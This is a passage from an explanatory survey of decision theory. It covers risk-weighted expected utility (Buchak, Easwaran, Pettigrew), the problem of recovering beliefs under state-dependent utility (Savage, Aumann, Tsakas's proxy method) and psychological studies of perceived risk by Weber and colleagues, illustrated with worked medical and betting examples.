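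Buchak separates utilities from the risk function in a more general way. Suppose a coin toss decides what someone gets, and they are indifferent between the two gambles in each of the first three rows.

| One gamble | The other gamble | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Heads $10, tails $150 | Heads $0, tails $170 | Indifferent |
| Heads $110, tails $150 | Heads $100, tails $170 | Indifferent |
| Heads $10, tails $50 | Heads $0, tails $70 | Indifferent |
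| Heads $110, tails $50 | Heads $100, tails $70 | Prefers the other gamble |

In the first two rows, an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails, whether the $10 is added to nothing or to $100. Heads is the worse side in all four of these gambles, so Buchak concludes that the two steps of $10 have the same utility. Expected utility then requires indifference in the last row too, because the same step of $10 is set against the same loss as in the third row. But heads is now the better side, and the extra $10 is no longer enough. Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(½) = ⅓ would make these choices, because the worse side counts twice as much for them as the better side.

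A pessimist might choose in the same way, believing that whichever side would pay less is more likely to come up. Buchak excludes this with a condition that keeps a person's probabilities fixed whatever depends on them. Dora believes that the chance of numbness is 10%. If offered a prize, she would not care whether winning it depended on the operation failing or on drawing the one red ball from a box of ten. Someone who raised a probability because the outcome was bad would rather bet on the operation failing than on the ball.

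### Refusing any chance at all

Some people say they would accept no risk at all of some outcome. In expected utility, a threshold of zero means either that there is nothing to gain or that the outcome is infinitely bad. Buchak's formula can also explain it by setting r(q) to 0 for every probability below 1. Only the worst outcome then counts, so the person will refuse any operation that might cause numbness. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. It has the strange result that an operation that leaves 3% of patients numb is no better than one that leaves 10% numb, because the worst outcome is the same.

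Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, removes this defect. He points out that the 0-to-1 range of the weights is only a convention, like the zero and unit of a utility scale. Weights that run between any other two finite numbers lead to the same choices. Weights without a finite limit allow new patterns of choice. For example, r(q) = −ln(1 − q) grows without limit as q approaches 1, which gives the worst outcome infinite weight.

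A patient with this function still refuses any operation that might cause numbness. But if two operations have the same worst outcome, the infinite parts cancel and the choice depends on the other outcomes. With numbness at 0 and the cure at 100, the old operation is worth 100 · −ln(0.10) ≈ 230 and the newer one 100 · −ln(0.03) ≈ 351, so a patient who has to have one of them prefers the newer. All of this patient's utilities are finite, so a person who says "I would accept no risk at all" does not necessarily think the outcome is infinitely bad.

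Easwaran's rule meets all the conditions from which Buchak derives her theory except the two meant to prevent infinite weights. He also considers functions that give infinite weight to both the best and the worst outcome. Someone with such a function could not compare the operation with leaving the wrist alone, because the operation's best outcome is better and its worst outcome is worse. It is hard to say whether anybody is like this, but some patients who say they can't decide may be.

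### Writing the risk into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility can try to keep it by describing the outcomes more fully. In the first Allais choice, a person who gambles and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows they gave up a sure million. If nothing with regret is worse enough than plain nothing, the usual choices fit expected utility. On the scale used above, with $5 million at 1.5, nothing with regret must have a utility below −4.

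The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists two worries about describing outcomes more finely, for example by including regret. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any choices fit the theory, so it rules nothing out. We may also need people to have preferences about impossible outcomes, such as getting nothing for certain and regretting having gambled.

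The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, deals with the first worry by specifying exactly how risk changes an outcome's utility. He had explained the method in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. He assigns utilities to an outcome together with the option that led to it, so a cure after a risky operation counts as different from a guaranteed cure. For Dora, at a 10% chance of numbness, we multiply the utility of the cure by r(0.9)/0.9 = 0.9, which makes it 90. We multiply the utility of numbness by (1 − 0.81)/0.1 = 1.9, which leaves it at 0. The ordinary expected utility of the operation is 0.9 · 90 + 0.1 · 0 = 81, the same as in Buchak's theory. The method works for every option, so Dora maximises expected utility after all. Pettigrew thinks it is natural to care about how an outcome came about. Following the philosopher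 Bernard Williams, he points out that a person may reasonably think it worse to kill someone than for that person to die in another way.

Buchak accepts that Pettigrew has found a consistent way of redescribing the outcomes, but she objects that the new utilities make no sense. If we add 100 to each of Dora's original utilities, numbness is at 100, her present wrist at 180 and the cure at 200, and her choices stay the same. But the cure after the operation is now worth 0.9 · 200 = 180, and numbness is worth 1.9 · 100 = 190. The expected utility is correct, at 181, yet numbness now ranks above the cure. If there is any fact about which of the two Dora prefers, Pettigrew's utilities do not track it. Buchak calls them a "muddle" of two attitudes.

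Pettigrew wants to keep expected utility because he thinks the value of an option should be an estimate of what the option will yield. Suppose one bet yields 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and a second bet has the prizes reversed. Expected utility values both at 50, and Dora values both at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first pair of estimates and 6,250 for Dora's, so hers are further from the truth. Buchak replies that Dora is judging how well a bet serves her aims, not forecasting what it will yield, and that for this purpose an error about a bad result matters more to her than an equal error about a good one. But Buchak counts it as a drawback of her own theory that we can no longer see people as trying to estimate the value of their options accurately.

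### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that caution like Dora's is not an attitude to the cure or to numbness, but they disagree that it is a third kind of attitude. Buchak describes desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit, and cautious people try to make the world fit their caution when they hedge their bets and turn down gambles. By her own test, then, caution seems to be a desire about how the chances are spread.

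Stefánsson and Bradley's theory builds on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people value anything that might be true. Stefánsson and Bradley include facts about chances. Dora can therefore give a value of 81 to a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of numbness, although the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 90. Expected utility theory requires her to value it at 90. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this amounts to requiring us not to care how likely something was once we know whether it has happened. They think this is a claim about what is worth caring about, so someone can reject it without being inconsistent.

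They also allow a person to have different attitudes to chances of different goods. A professional gambler may care only about average winnings in the casino but be extremely careful with his health. Buchak's risk function applies to everything a person values, so Dora's choices would count against the theory if she were neutral about gambles for money after we had allowed for how she values money.

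The theories also differ over what people should do when they do not know the chances. Suppose that in one operation every patient has a 10% chance of numbness. Another operation is safe for nine patients in ten but always causes numbness in the tenth, who has an unusual nerve that no test can find. Dora's credence in numbness is 10% either way, so in Buchak's theory both operations are worth 81 to her. In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, she should prefer the second, which is worth 0.9 · 100 + 0.1 · 0 = 90 because her chance of numbness is already either 0 or 1 and she doesn't know which.

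In experiments, however, most people will pay more to bet on a coin they know to be fair than on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, although they are equally confident of heads with each. Buchak's theory gives the two bets the same value, and Stefánsson and Bradley count this against it. They explain the preference by supposing that a half chance of a prize is worth more than half as much as the prize for certain. But that is the opposite of Dora's attitude, and by itself it would make people like gambles. To account for someone who avoids both gambles and the trick coin, Stefánsson and Bradley have to add that extra money is worth less and less to that person. This is somewhat awkward after Rabin's result, because the falling value of money would again have to explain why people refuse small bets.

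### Whether Ana and Dora differ only in values

If the operation left 13% of patients numb, Ana would accept it and Dora would refuse, though they agree about the probability. An expected utility theorist who knew only this would say they have different values and would probably give Dora utilities like Emil's. But once Dora had signed the form for next month, no utilities for the three outcomes would fit her choices, and the theorist would have to conclude that one of those choices was a mistake.

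Buchak would say that Ana and Dora have the same values and pursue them differently. Pettigrew would say that their values differ, because the same cure is worth less to Dora when she had to run a risk to get it. Stefánsson and Bradley would also say that their values differ, but in how they value chances. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "values" should cover. On all three views, Ana and Dora feel the same about the cure, their wrists as they are now and numb fingertips when no chance is involved, and something else explains why Dora refuses.

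The word still matters to anyone who hopes to change Dora's mind. Emil's limit would rise to 20% if he came to think of numb fingertips as Ana does, but Dora already thinks of them that way.

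## Recovering beliefs and values from choices

Ana and Ben took their 10% from the surgeon's record, so we could treat the probability as known and ask what their choices implied about their values. Often there is no such record. If Ben then refuses the operation, we learn only that the chance of numbness he has in mind is above his threshold, and we know neither number. He may think numbness is likely and not mind it much, or think it unlikely and dread it.

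It would help to find his probability separately. We could ask him, but the figure he gives may be too high because the outcome is bad. Economists have usually preferred to infer beliefs from the bets people are willing to take.

### Savage's method

Suppose someone can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if it snows. If they choose rain, they presumably think rain is more likely, because the prize is the same. To get a number, we can compare rain with a draw from a box of 100 balls. If they would rather bet on rain when 29 of the balls are red, but on drawing a red ball when 31 are red, they give rain a probability of about 30%. Savage compared many events with one another instead of using known chances, but the idea is the same.

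The method works only if $100 is worth as much to the person when it rains as when it snows. Decision theorists call each way the uncertain facts may turn out a "state of the world", and call a utility "state-dependent" if it varies with the state.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives an example in which the assumption fails. Guillain-Barré syndrome has completely paralysed a man, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would enjoy money more if he were well enough to spend it with her. Suppose that each dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers, and that within either state she values every dollar equally.

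She can have $100 if he recovers or $100 if she draws a red ball. Each dollar of the first prize is worth 0.1 · 2 = 0.2 to her now. The draw has nothing to do with her husband's health, so a dollar won on it is worth 2 with a probability of 0.1 and 1 with a probability of 0.9, which averages 1.1. She is therefore indifferent when the proportion of red balls is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%.

An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both states will conclude that she gives her husband an 18% chance.

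The error can be much larger. In Tsakas's own figures, an insurer offers to pay the wife $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed, and she will pay no more than $10,000 for the policy. The observer concludes that she thinks paralysis is 10% likely and recovery 90% likely, the reverse of what she believes. This choice implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralysed. Such a large difference is hard to imagine, but her choices don't rule it out.

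Ben's bets would overstate the probability he assigns to numbness, whereas the wife's bets understated hers. If his fingertips went numb, he would lose his income, so a dollar might then be worth three times as much to him. He believes the chance of numbness is 10%, but his bets would imply 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Money would be worth about the same to Ana either way, so her bets would imply 10%. Anyone who trusted the bets would think that Ana and Ben disagreed about the chance of numbness, and might even attribute the difference to a severity effect.

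### Why more bets do not help

An observer might hope to catch the mistake by offering the wife more bets, with different prizes. No number of them would be enough. Suppose there are several states, the person gives state s the probability p(s), and a prize x in that state has the utility u(x, s). The expected utility of an option that pays x(s) in each state is the sum over all the states of

p(s)·u(x(s), s).

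Suppose we choose any positive number c(s) for each state, multiply all the utilities in that state by c(s), and divide its probability by c(s). Each product of probability and utility stays the same because c(s) cancels. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum, K. This also divides the value of every option by K. The ranking of the options doesn't change, so the person makes the same choices.

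Because we can choose any c(s), we can reach any probabilities we like, as long as none is zero. These four descriptions of the wife all predict the same choices among bets on her husband's health:

| Chance of recovery | Value of a dollar if he recovers | Value of a dollar if he stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 18% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 1 |

In each row, the odds of recovery multiplied by the ratio of the two dollar values equal 2/9. An observer can infer only this product from her bets, a limit that economists call the identification problem. Savage's method in effect picks the second row, because a dollar there is worth the same in both states.

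Researchers who pay people for accurate forecasts have the same problem. A common method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays $100 less a penalty that grows with the square of the error. If the wife reports a chance of recovery r, she receives 100·(1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if her husband recovers and 100·(1 − r²) if he does not. Someone who values a dollar equally in both cases does best by reporting what they believe. The wife's expected utility is 92.9 if she reports 10% and 93.6 if she reports 18%, so the payment gives her a reason to misreport.

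### Aumann's letter to Savage

Aumann (1987) wrote to Savage about the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze later printed. In the original story, a man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr Smith and works out how he would bet under four different reactions to her death.

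In the first case, he becomes more cautious if she dies. A prize of x dollars is worth x to him if she lives and only √x if she dies. Suppose he thinks both outcomes equally likely. He can bet that the operation will fail, or that it will succeed and he will also draw the one red ball from a box of five. He gives this combination a probability of 10%. For a prize of $100 he bets on the combination, which is worth 0.1 · 100 = 10 to him, against 0.5 · 10 = 5 for failure. For $9 he bets on failure, which is worth 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, against 0.1 · 9 = 0.9 for the combination. An observer who assumed that he always bets on the more likely event would have to conclude that he thinks failure both less likely and more likely than the combination.

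In the second, he renounces worldly goods and would rather not have money, so he prefers a bet that can never pay to a bet on failure. Savage's conditions on preferences exclude both reactions, so an observer would at least notice that something was wrong.

The other two Mr Smiths satisfy all of Savage's conditions. The devastated Mr Smith no longer cares how much money he has if his wife dies, so he never bets that her operation will fail, as if he thought failure impossible. The downhearted Mr Smith enjoys money half as much if she dies. He believes the operation has an even chance of success, but he bets as if the chance were 2/3.

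Savage admitted in his reply that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". He suggested treating "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has recovered" as different outcomes. But his theory requires people to rank options that yield any outcome in any state, so Mr Smith would have to consider an option that yields "$50 and she has recovered" even if the operation kills her. Defenders of expected utility met a similar difficulty when they wrote regret into the outcomes of Allais's gambles. Baccelli adds that the suggestion rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume it.

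### Whether the ambiguity matters

Some decision theorists see no problem with Savage's approach. Every row of the wife's table predicts that she will buy the same insurance at the same price, so an economist who wants to predict her purchases can use the simplest row. On this view a probability is only part of a convenient summary of her choices, and it is a mistake to ask which row contains her real belief.

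Tsakas answers that people use beliefs for other purposes. Suppose the husband's employer will renew his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and relies on the wife's judgement because she knows his condition best. If the employer takes the 90% figure from her insurance choices, he will renew the contract even though she thinks her husband will probably stay paralysed. Similarly, an investor who consults a housing expert wants to know what the expert believes about prices, not which houses the expert will buy.

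Researchers who study political bias also need to separate beliefs from values. Democrats and Republicans give very different probabilities for who will win an election, even when researchers pay them for accuracy. They may hold different beliefs, but if each side would value money more under its own candidate, some of the gap could arise even if their beliefs were identical. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that a government deciding whether to regulate misinformation would need to know whether the gap reflects a real difference in beliefs.

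This seems a good answer, at least for anyone who thinks the wife believes something about her husband whether or not she bets on it. The ambiguity also matters for prediction once we go beyond bets, because the proof covers only options that change what the person receives in each state. If the wife could pay for a treatment that improved her husband's chances, the four rows would no longer predict the same choices, because the products in the sum stay the same only if the probabilities do.

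### Evidence beyond bets

Drèze used this fact in 1961. His example is an archer who can bet on whether he will hit a target. If he stands to win $100 by missing, he may miss on purpose, so his bet doesn't show what he believes about his skill. Drèze's theory allows for the person's influence over events and uses it to separate beliefs from values. This method does not work for Mr Smith, who has no influence over the operation, or for anything that has already happened.

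Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking about imaginary lotteries over combinations such as "$100 and he has recovered", with all the chances stated. Because the chances are stated, the wife's own belief about her husband does not affect her answers, which show what money is worth to her in each state. Suppose a dollar is worth 2 to her if he recovers and 1 if he does not. Her ordinary bets show the product of probability and value in each state, 0.2 and 0.9. Dividing these by the values gives her real probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9.

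The difficulty is that she must also compare "$100 and he has recovered" with "$0 and he is still paralysed", a choice nobody could ever offer her. Economists who want to base everything on observable choices find this hard to accept, but Baccelli thinks they have to. He argues that choices alone can never identify a person's beliefs about an event that the person cannot influence.

Other proposals also need unusual or plentiful data. In Peter Fishburn's work, people compare an option they would have if one event happened with one they would have if another did. Karni suggested offering larger and larger payments, assuming that there is a limit to how much money can be worth in any state. That requires a huge budget or imaginary money. Jay Lu's method, published in 2019, involves giving people information and observing how their choices change, but it may need very many choices.

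Tsakas's 2021 method requires only one more choice, but it shows only whether a reported belief is too high or too low. Suppose the researcher can pay for extra physiotherapy, which will improve the husband's chances by some unknown amount. The wife chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, if the coin lands heads, she wins $100 and he gets the physiotherapy, and if it lands tails, they get neither. In the second, heads brings only the $100 and tails only the physiotherapy.

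Both tosses give her the same chance of the prize and him the same chance of the physiotherapy, but the two come together only in the first. If the physiotherapy would raise his chance from 10% to 20%, the prize is worth 0.2 · 200 + 0.8 · 100 = 120 to her alongside it and 110 without it, so she chooses the first toss. She would choose it however much the physiotherapy helped, because money is worth more to her if he recovers. The researcher can conclude that the 18% she reported is too high. If she had chosen the second toss, it would have been too low, and if she had been indifferent, it would have been right.

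### The placebo question

Tsakas's proxy method finds a person's probability for one uncertain event by using a second, called the proxy. The proxy is connected with the first event, but the person does not care about it once the first is settled. Alaoui and Penta's yardstick similarly uses a second good to separate the value of money from dislike of risk.

In the main example, the husband is eligible for a trial of a promising drug. He is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which he got. He does not know he is in a trial, so his own hopes cannot affect the result. His wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery without the trial, and so the same chance if he gets the placebo. Suppose she thinks the drug would raise it to 70%.

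Once she knows whether he recovered, she can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to work out how likely it is that his pill was the placebo. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. The chance that he gets the drug and recovers is 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35. If he recovers, the probability that he had the placebo is therefore 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. If he stays paralysed, it is 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

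The researcher knows none of these beliefs and has to infer them from the wife's choices. First, he asks her how likely it is that her husband had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he does not. He pays her for the accuracy of each answer only if that case occurs. If her husband recovers, every dollar is worth 2 to her whichever pill he took. The 2 multiplies both sides of the bet and cancels, so she has no reason to report anything but the 12.5% she believes. If he does not recover, every dollar is worth 1 to her whichever pill he took, so she has no reason to report anything but 75%.

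Next, the researcher finds the overall chance of recovery in the trial, R. Her two answers, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, must average to the known 50% chance of the placebo:

0.125·R + 0.75·(1 − R) = 0.5

so R = 0.4. This is not yet the answer, because it includes the help that she expects from the drug. Multiplying the chance of each outcome by her answers gives the chance of every combination:

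| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the placebo row, the probability of recovery is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. This is how likely she thinks her husband is to recover without the trial, and the researcher has inferred it from her answers to two questions about a pill.

He does not need to know how good she thinks the drug is. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) works through a case in which she is less hopeful about the drug. She now puts the probability that her husband had the placebo at 20% if he recovers and 60% if he does not. The same steps give R = 0.25, and her belief about recovery without the drug is again 10%. Her belief about recovery with it is now 40%.

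A researcher who cannot find a suitable trial can use another proxy. In one of Tsakas's examples, half of all men carry a gene that affects recovery and has no other consequences. The researcher asks how likely the husband is to carry the gene if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. This example has no placebo, and R is the wife's belief itself.

### Where the method can fail

The method requires four conditions. The person must not care about the proxy once the original question is settled. Some part of the proxy, such as the placebo, must leave the original belief unchanged. The person must accept the stated chances of the proxy. Finally, the two answers must differ. If they are the same, the person considers the pill and the recovery unrelated, and any value of R would fit.

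Only the last of these can be confirmed from the person's choices, and only if the first holds. Tsakas compares the proxy with the instrumental variables that economists use to study cause and effect. When economists can't assume that a cause is unrelated to everything else that affects the result, they look for something that affects the result only through that cause. They can't prove this assumption either, but it may be easier to believe. In the same way, it is easier to believe that the wife would not care which pill her husband took than that she would not care whether he recovered.

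Even so, she might care whether her husband received the drug or the placebo. The drug could have side effects, though Tsakas's example assumes it has none. And if he stays paralysed after the placebo, the drug may still help him later, whereas if he has already had the drug, that hope is gone. Money might then be worth different amounts to her in the two cases. Pride can cause the same problem. A mathematics student who has lost a contest may prefer to learn that her opponents had extra training, so their training would be a poor proxy for her belief about winning.

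The way the researcher states the chances can also lead him to the wrong conclusion. Suppose he tells the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that half the doctors he consulted were charlatans who guess at random, while the real experts are right 80% of the time. Because she expects her husband to stay paralysed, the favourable prediction makes her suspect a charlatan, and she puts the chance that the doctor is one at about 66%, not 50%. She would put it at 38% if she knew her husband would recover and 71% if she knew he would not, and these two answers don't depend on how likely she thought recovery was. A researcher who combined them with 50% would therefore conclude that she gave her husband an even chance of recovery, whatever she actually believed. Tsakas solves this by telling her that half of the *favourable* predictions came from charlatans, which fixes the figure at 50%.

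The method also assumes that people follow Bayes' rule, but they often don't. Suppose the wife responds too weakly to evidence, so that the odds she reports are the square roots of the correct ones. Her answers would be about 27% and 63% instead of 12.5% and 75%, and the researcher would calculate a 20% chance of recovery, which is a larger error than the one in her ordinary bets. Tsakas suggests measuring how strongly each person responds to evidence in a separate task, such as drawing balls from urns, and using the result to correct their answers.

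Small errors also matter when the proxy has little effect. If the wife thought the drug would raise the chance of recovery only from 10% to 12%, the correct answers would be 45.5% and 50.6%. If she rounded them to 45% and 51%, the researcher would get 15% instead of 10%. He therefore needs a proxy that has a strong effect and that she doesn't care about.

### From beliefs back to values

Once we know the wife's belief, we can use her bets to learn about her values. She believes the odds of recovery are 1 to 9, but her bets imply odds of 2 to 9, so a dollar must be worth twice as much to her if her husband recovers as if he doesn't. If she had made the insurance choices in Tsakas's version, by the same calculation a dollar would be worth 81 times as much.

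Tsakas goes further and says that she prefers the state in which money is worth more to her. This fits the wife, but it would imply that Ben prefers numb fingertips, since he would need money most then. Bets can show how much an extra dollar is worth to someone in a state, but not how much being in that state is worth to them. If we add a constant to all of the wife's utilities in the state where her husband recovers, she gains that constant whenever he recovers, whatever she has bet. None of her choices among bets will change, so they cannot show how much she wants him to recover.

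To learn how much Ben has to lose, we need a choice that affects the chance of numbness, such as his decision about the operation. If a good proxy shows that he believes the chance is 10%, his refusal means that the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain. If we relied on his ordinary bets, we would put his belief at 25% and conclude only that the loss is more than three times the gain.

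## What differs between people who take different risks

Tsakas needs several steps to recover one person's belief about one event. Psychologists who compare many people usually take a shorter route and ask them how risky an option seems, how much they expect to gain from it and whether they would take it. They use the answers to tell whether someone who looks bold sees less danger than other people, expects more benefit or minds the danger less.

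### The risk–return model

The method comes from finance, where Markowitz treated the price an investor would pay for an asset as its expected return less a deduction for its risk. Elke Weber and other psychologists turned this into a model of choice in general:

willingness = a · expected benefit + b · perceived riskiness + c

The person rates the benefit and riskiness of various options, and researchers estimate a, b and c from how willing the person is to take them. Weber calls b the perceived-risk attitude. It is negative for someone who prefers whichever of two equally beneficial options they judge less risky, and positive for someone who prefers the one they judge riskier.

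Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, estimated these numbers from students' ratings on scales from 1 to 5. For recreational activities such as bungee jumping, the averages were a = 0.38, b = −0.16 and c = 2.31. Suppose two students both have these coefficients. One rates the benefit of a jump at 4 and its riskiness at 2, so the model puts this student's willingness at 2.31 + 1.52 − 0.32 = 3.51. The other rates the benefit at 2 and the riskiness at 4, which gives 2.31 + 0.76 − 0.64 = 2.43. The first student looks much bolder, although both mind risk equally.

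Expected utility theory has no separate measure of risk, which is why it explained Clara's refusal poorly. The risk–return model treats riskiness as something people can report separately from their choices.

The two theories can still agree. Suppose someone's utility for an amount m is m − k·m², where k is a small positive number. The average of m² is the square of the average payoff plus the variance, so if the average payoff is μ, the expected utility of a gamble is

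μ − k·μ² − k·variance.

If several gambles have the same average payoff, a person with a concave quadratic utility function prefers the one with the lowest variance, as the standard model in finance assumes. Other utility functions correspond to other measures of risk.

Perceived riskiness is not a probability, however. Ben would presumably rate the operation as riskier than Ana would, and the model would record that he perceives more risk, although they agree about the chance and differ only in how much they have to lose. Weber (1999), in *Who's Afraid of a Little Risk?*, gives the similar example of a woman who must make a large mortgage payment next year or lose her house. She may see a steady investment as risky because it cannot earn the money in time, even if she agrees with everyone else about its likely returns.

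### Choices that reverse between gains and losses

Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss, so they seem to dislike risk with gains and like it with losses. Mellers, Schwartz and Weber (1997), in *Do risk attitudes reflect in the eye of the beholder?*, showed people pairs of gambles for money and asked which they would choose and which was riskier. Their choices reversed between gains and losses as usual, but for both, the most common pattern was to choose the gamble they judged less risky. According to Weber, two-thirds of the people whose choices reversed also changed their minds about which option was riskier, typically seeing the sure loss as the riskier option when they faced losses.

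Calling a sure loss risky is odd. Perhaps these people meant only that it was worse. If so, we learn nothing from their preference for the "less risky" option.

Weber and Milliman's *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997) provides some evidence against this reading. They interviewed 54 people who had travelled to the University of Chicago by train and asked them to imagine a 60-minute journey costing $3. Participants then chose one train from each of several pairs with equal average journey times. In one pair, for example, one train had a 30% chance of saving 40 minutes and the other would always save either 10 or 15 minutes. In other pairs, both trains were slower than the current one. Later, participants said which train in each pair was riskier.

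People chose the less predictable train 61% of the time when the trains were faster, but chose the more predictable one 62% of the time when the trains were slower. They judged the less predictable train riskier 85% of the time when the trains were slower, but only 59% of the time when they were faster. In 34% of judgements about the faster trains, they considered the more predictable one riskier, apparently because it offered no chance of a large saving.

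Weber and Milliman classified each person's attitude to risk in three ways and checked whether it was the same for faster and slower trains. The last column shows how many matches to expect if the two attitudes were unrelated.

| How they classified people | Same attitude for faster and slower trains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| By the shape of the utility function | 22% | 26% |
| By the same function, after allowing for how much they valued the time | 37% | 30% |
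| By whether they chose the train they judged riskier | 76% | 35% |

Perceived-risk attitude was clearly the most stable. Twelve people consistently chose the train they called riskier, whether the trains were faster or slower, so they were not using "riskier" to mean "worse". The 19 people who consistently chose the train they called less risky may have been using it that way.

This experiment separates beliefs, values and attitude better than most. The researchers told people the chances, so differences in belief could hardly explain their choices. They also asked what people would pay for a faster train, which measured how much they valued time without involving a gamble, much as Alaoui and Penta would use their yardstick. But they did not ask why a train seemed risky.

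Their other experiment used 24 people with stock market experience, nearly all business students. In each of two sessions, participants started with an imaginary $100,000 and had ten chances to invest in one of six stocks. In one session the program mostly raised the price of the stock they chose, and in the other it mostly lowered it. Investors kept the same stock from one round to the next 55% of the time when they were winning and 30% when they were losing. Their ratings of the stocks' riskiness also changed.

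Even so, 20 of the 24 had the same perceived-risk attitude in both sessions. About 14 matches would have occurred by chance, because most people avoided perceived risk in each session. Fifteen of the 20 tended to choose stocks they rated as less risky, and five tended to choose stocks they rated as riskier. On average, the five put 83% of their money into stocks and the fifteen put in 46%. The researchers had not used the amounts invested to classify anyone, so this is good evidence that the attitude reflects more than how people use the word "risky".

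The investors did not know the chances, so a high riskiness rating could mean that they expected the stock to fall, or it could reflect their own idea of what makes a stock risky. They could all see the same figures, including each stock's beta, which measures how strongly its price moves with the market. The correlation between riskiness ratings and beta was 0.99 for one investor and −0.25 for another.

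Weber and Milliman warn that neither experiment shows that people judge how risky an option is before they choose. People may choose first, and the choice may then influence how risky they think the option is.

### Areas of life, and men and women

Weber, Blais and Betz asked 121 students about 50 activities in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The activities included never wearing a seat belt, cheating on an exam and asking the boss for a raise. For each one, students rated how likely they were to do it, how risky it was and how much they would benefit from it.

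The researchers compared each student's willingness to take risks with that of the others. Nobody was cautious in all five areas, and only four students were bold in all of them. But when the researchers estimated each student's b in each area, only three students had a clearly positive b in any area. Students who took a risk usually thought that it was small or that the benefit was large. Students who scored high on sensation seeking, a personality measure of the appetite for thrills, were more willing to take risks because they also saw less risk, more benefit or both. Their b was no different from that of other students.

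Each estimate of b rested on only ten activities, so many were imprecise. The researchers classified 72 of 116 students as neutral in the area of money, which may mean only that the data were too sparse to show an effect. Perceived-risk attitude had the same sign in most areas, but students who minded risk more than others in one area were not noticeably more likely to do so in another. Weber and colleagues doubt that this attitude will be a very informative trait.

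Men and women differed much as bold and cautious students did. Among the 560 students in the first stage, men were more willing than women to take risks in every area except social life. They also rated the risks as smaller and expected more benefit. None of the coefficients differed significantly between the sexes, and Weber and colleagues conclude that men and women differ in what they perceive, not in how much they mind risk.

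A rough calculation suggests that seeing more danger explains only a small part of women's greater caution about recreational risks. Men's average willingness was 3.20 and women's was 2.80, a gap of 0.40. Women rated the activities 0.33 points riskier, which, multiplied by the coefficient for perceived risk (b = −0.16), accounts for about 0.05 of the gap. For perceived benefits to account for the rest, men would have had to rate them about 0.9 points higher than women did, which is a lot on a five-point scale. The calculation is not exact, because errors in the ratings tend to make such coefficients too small.

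Students who rated an activity's benefit as high also tended to rate its risk as low, with an average correlation of −0.46, even though activities that offer more benefit usually carry more risk. Other researchers have found the same. The most likely reason is that people's general feeling about an activity affects both ratings. A man who calls a hard ski run fairly safe may think he is unlikely to fall, may think he would not much mind a broken leg, or may simply love skiing. Nobody asked the students for a probability, so we can't tell which of these explains their ratings.

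Weber also describes an experiment in which men and women priced investments. Women rated the investments as riskier and offered less for them. The estimates of b, −3.11 for men and −3.95 for women, did not differ significantly. But the women's estimate is about a quarter larger in magnitude, and studies of this kind typically had only 50 to 100 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a real difference in attitude.

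Research on entrepreneurs comes closer to showing a difference in belief. Weber and Milliman cite work by Arnold Cooper and colleagues, who found that entrepreneurs were too optimistic about the risks of their ventures but did not like risk more than other managers did.

### Four countries

In an earlier study, Christopher Hsee and Weber found that Chinese students were more willing than American students to choose a gamble over a sure amount, both for gains and for losses. In *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception* (1998), Weber and Hsee asked students in four countries to price 12 investments, each with three possible results. The chances were stated in numbers and shown in a picture, and the average payoff across the investments was $682. The researchers converted the amounts for Poland and China according to students' living costs.

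| Students | Average price offered | Riskiness (0 to 100) | Average b | Share who paid less for options they found riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 American | $320 | 52.2 | −1.59 | 76% |
| 31 German | about $310 | 47.4 | −1.18 | 71% |
| 81 Polish | $352 | 46.8 | −1.22 | 70% |
| 85 Chinese | $487 | 41.9 | −0.66 | 67% |

Chinese students offered the highest prices for the investments and rated them the least risky. The students' own ratings of riskiness predicted their prices better than the variance did. Weber and Hsee conclude that students from different countries differ in how risky they find the investments but have similar attitudes to perceived risk. The evidence for similar attitudes is weaker than the evidence for different ratings. The average b, which measures attitude to perceived risk, was more than twice as large for Americans as for the Chinese, and the difference fell just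 short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Weber and Hsee explain the lower ratings by what they call the cushion hypothesis, that a large loss does less damage in a society where relatives are expected to help the person who suffers it. The four countries' ratings were in the predicted order, but four is very few, and the countries differ in many other ways.

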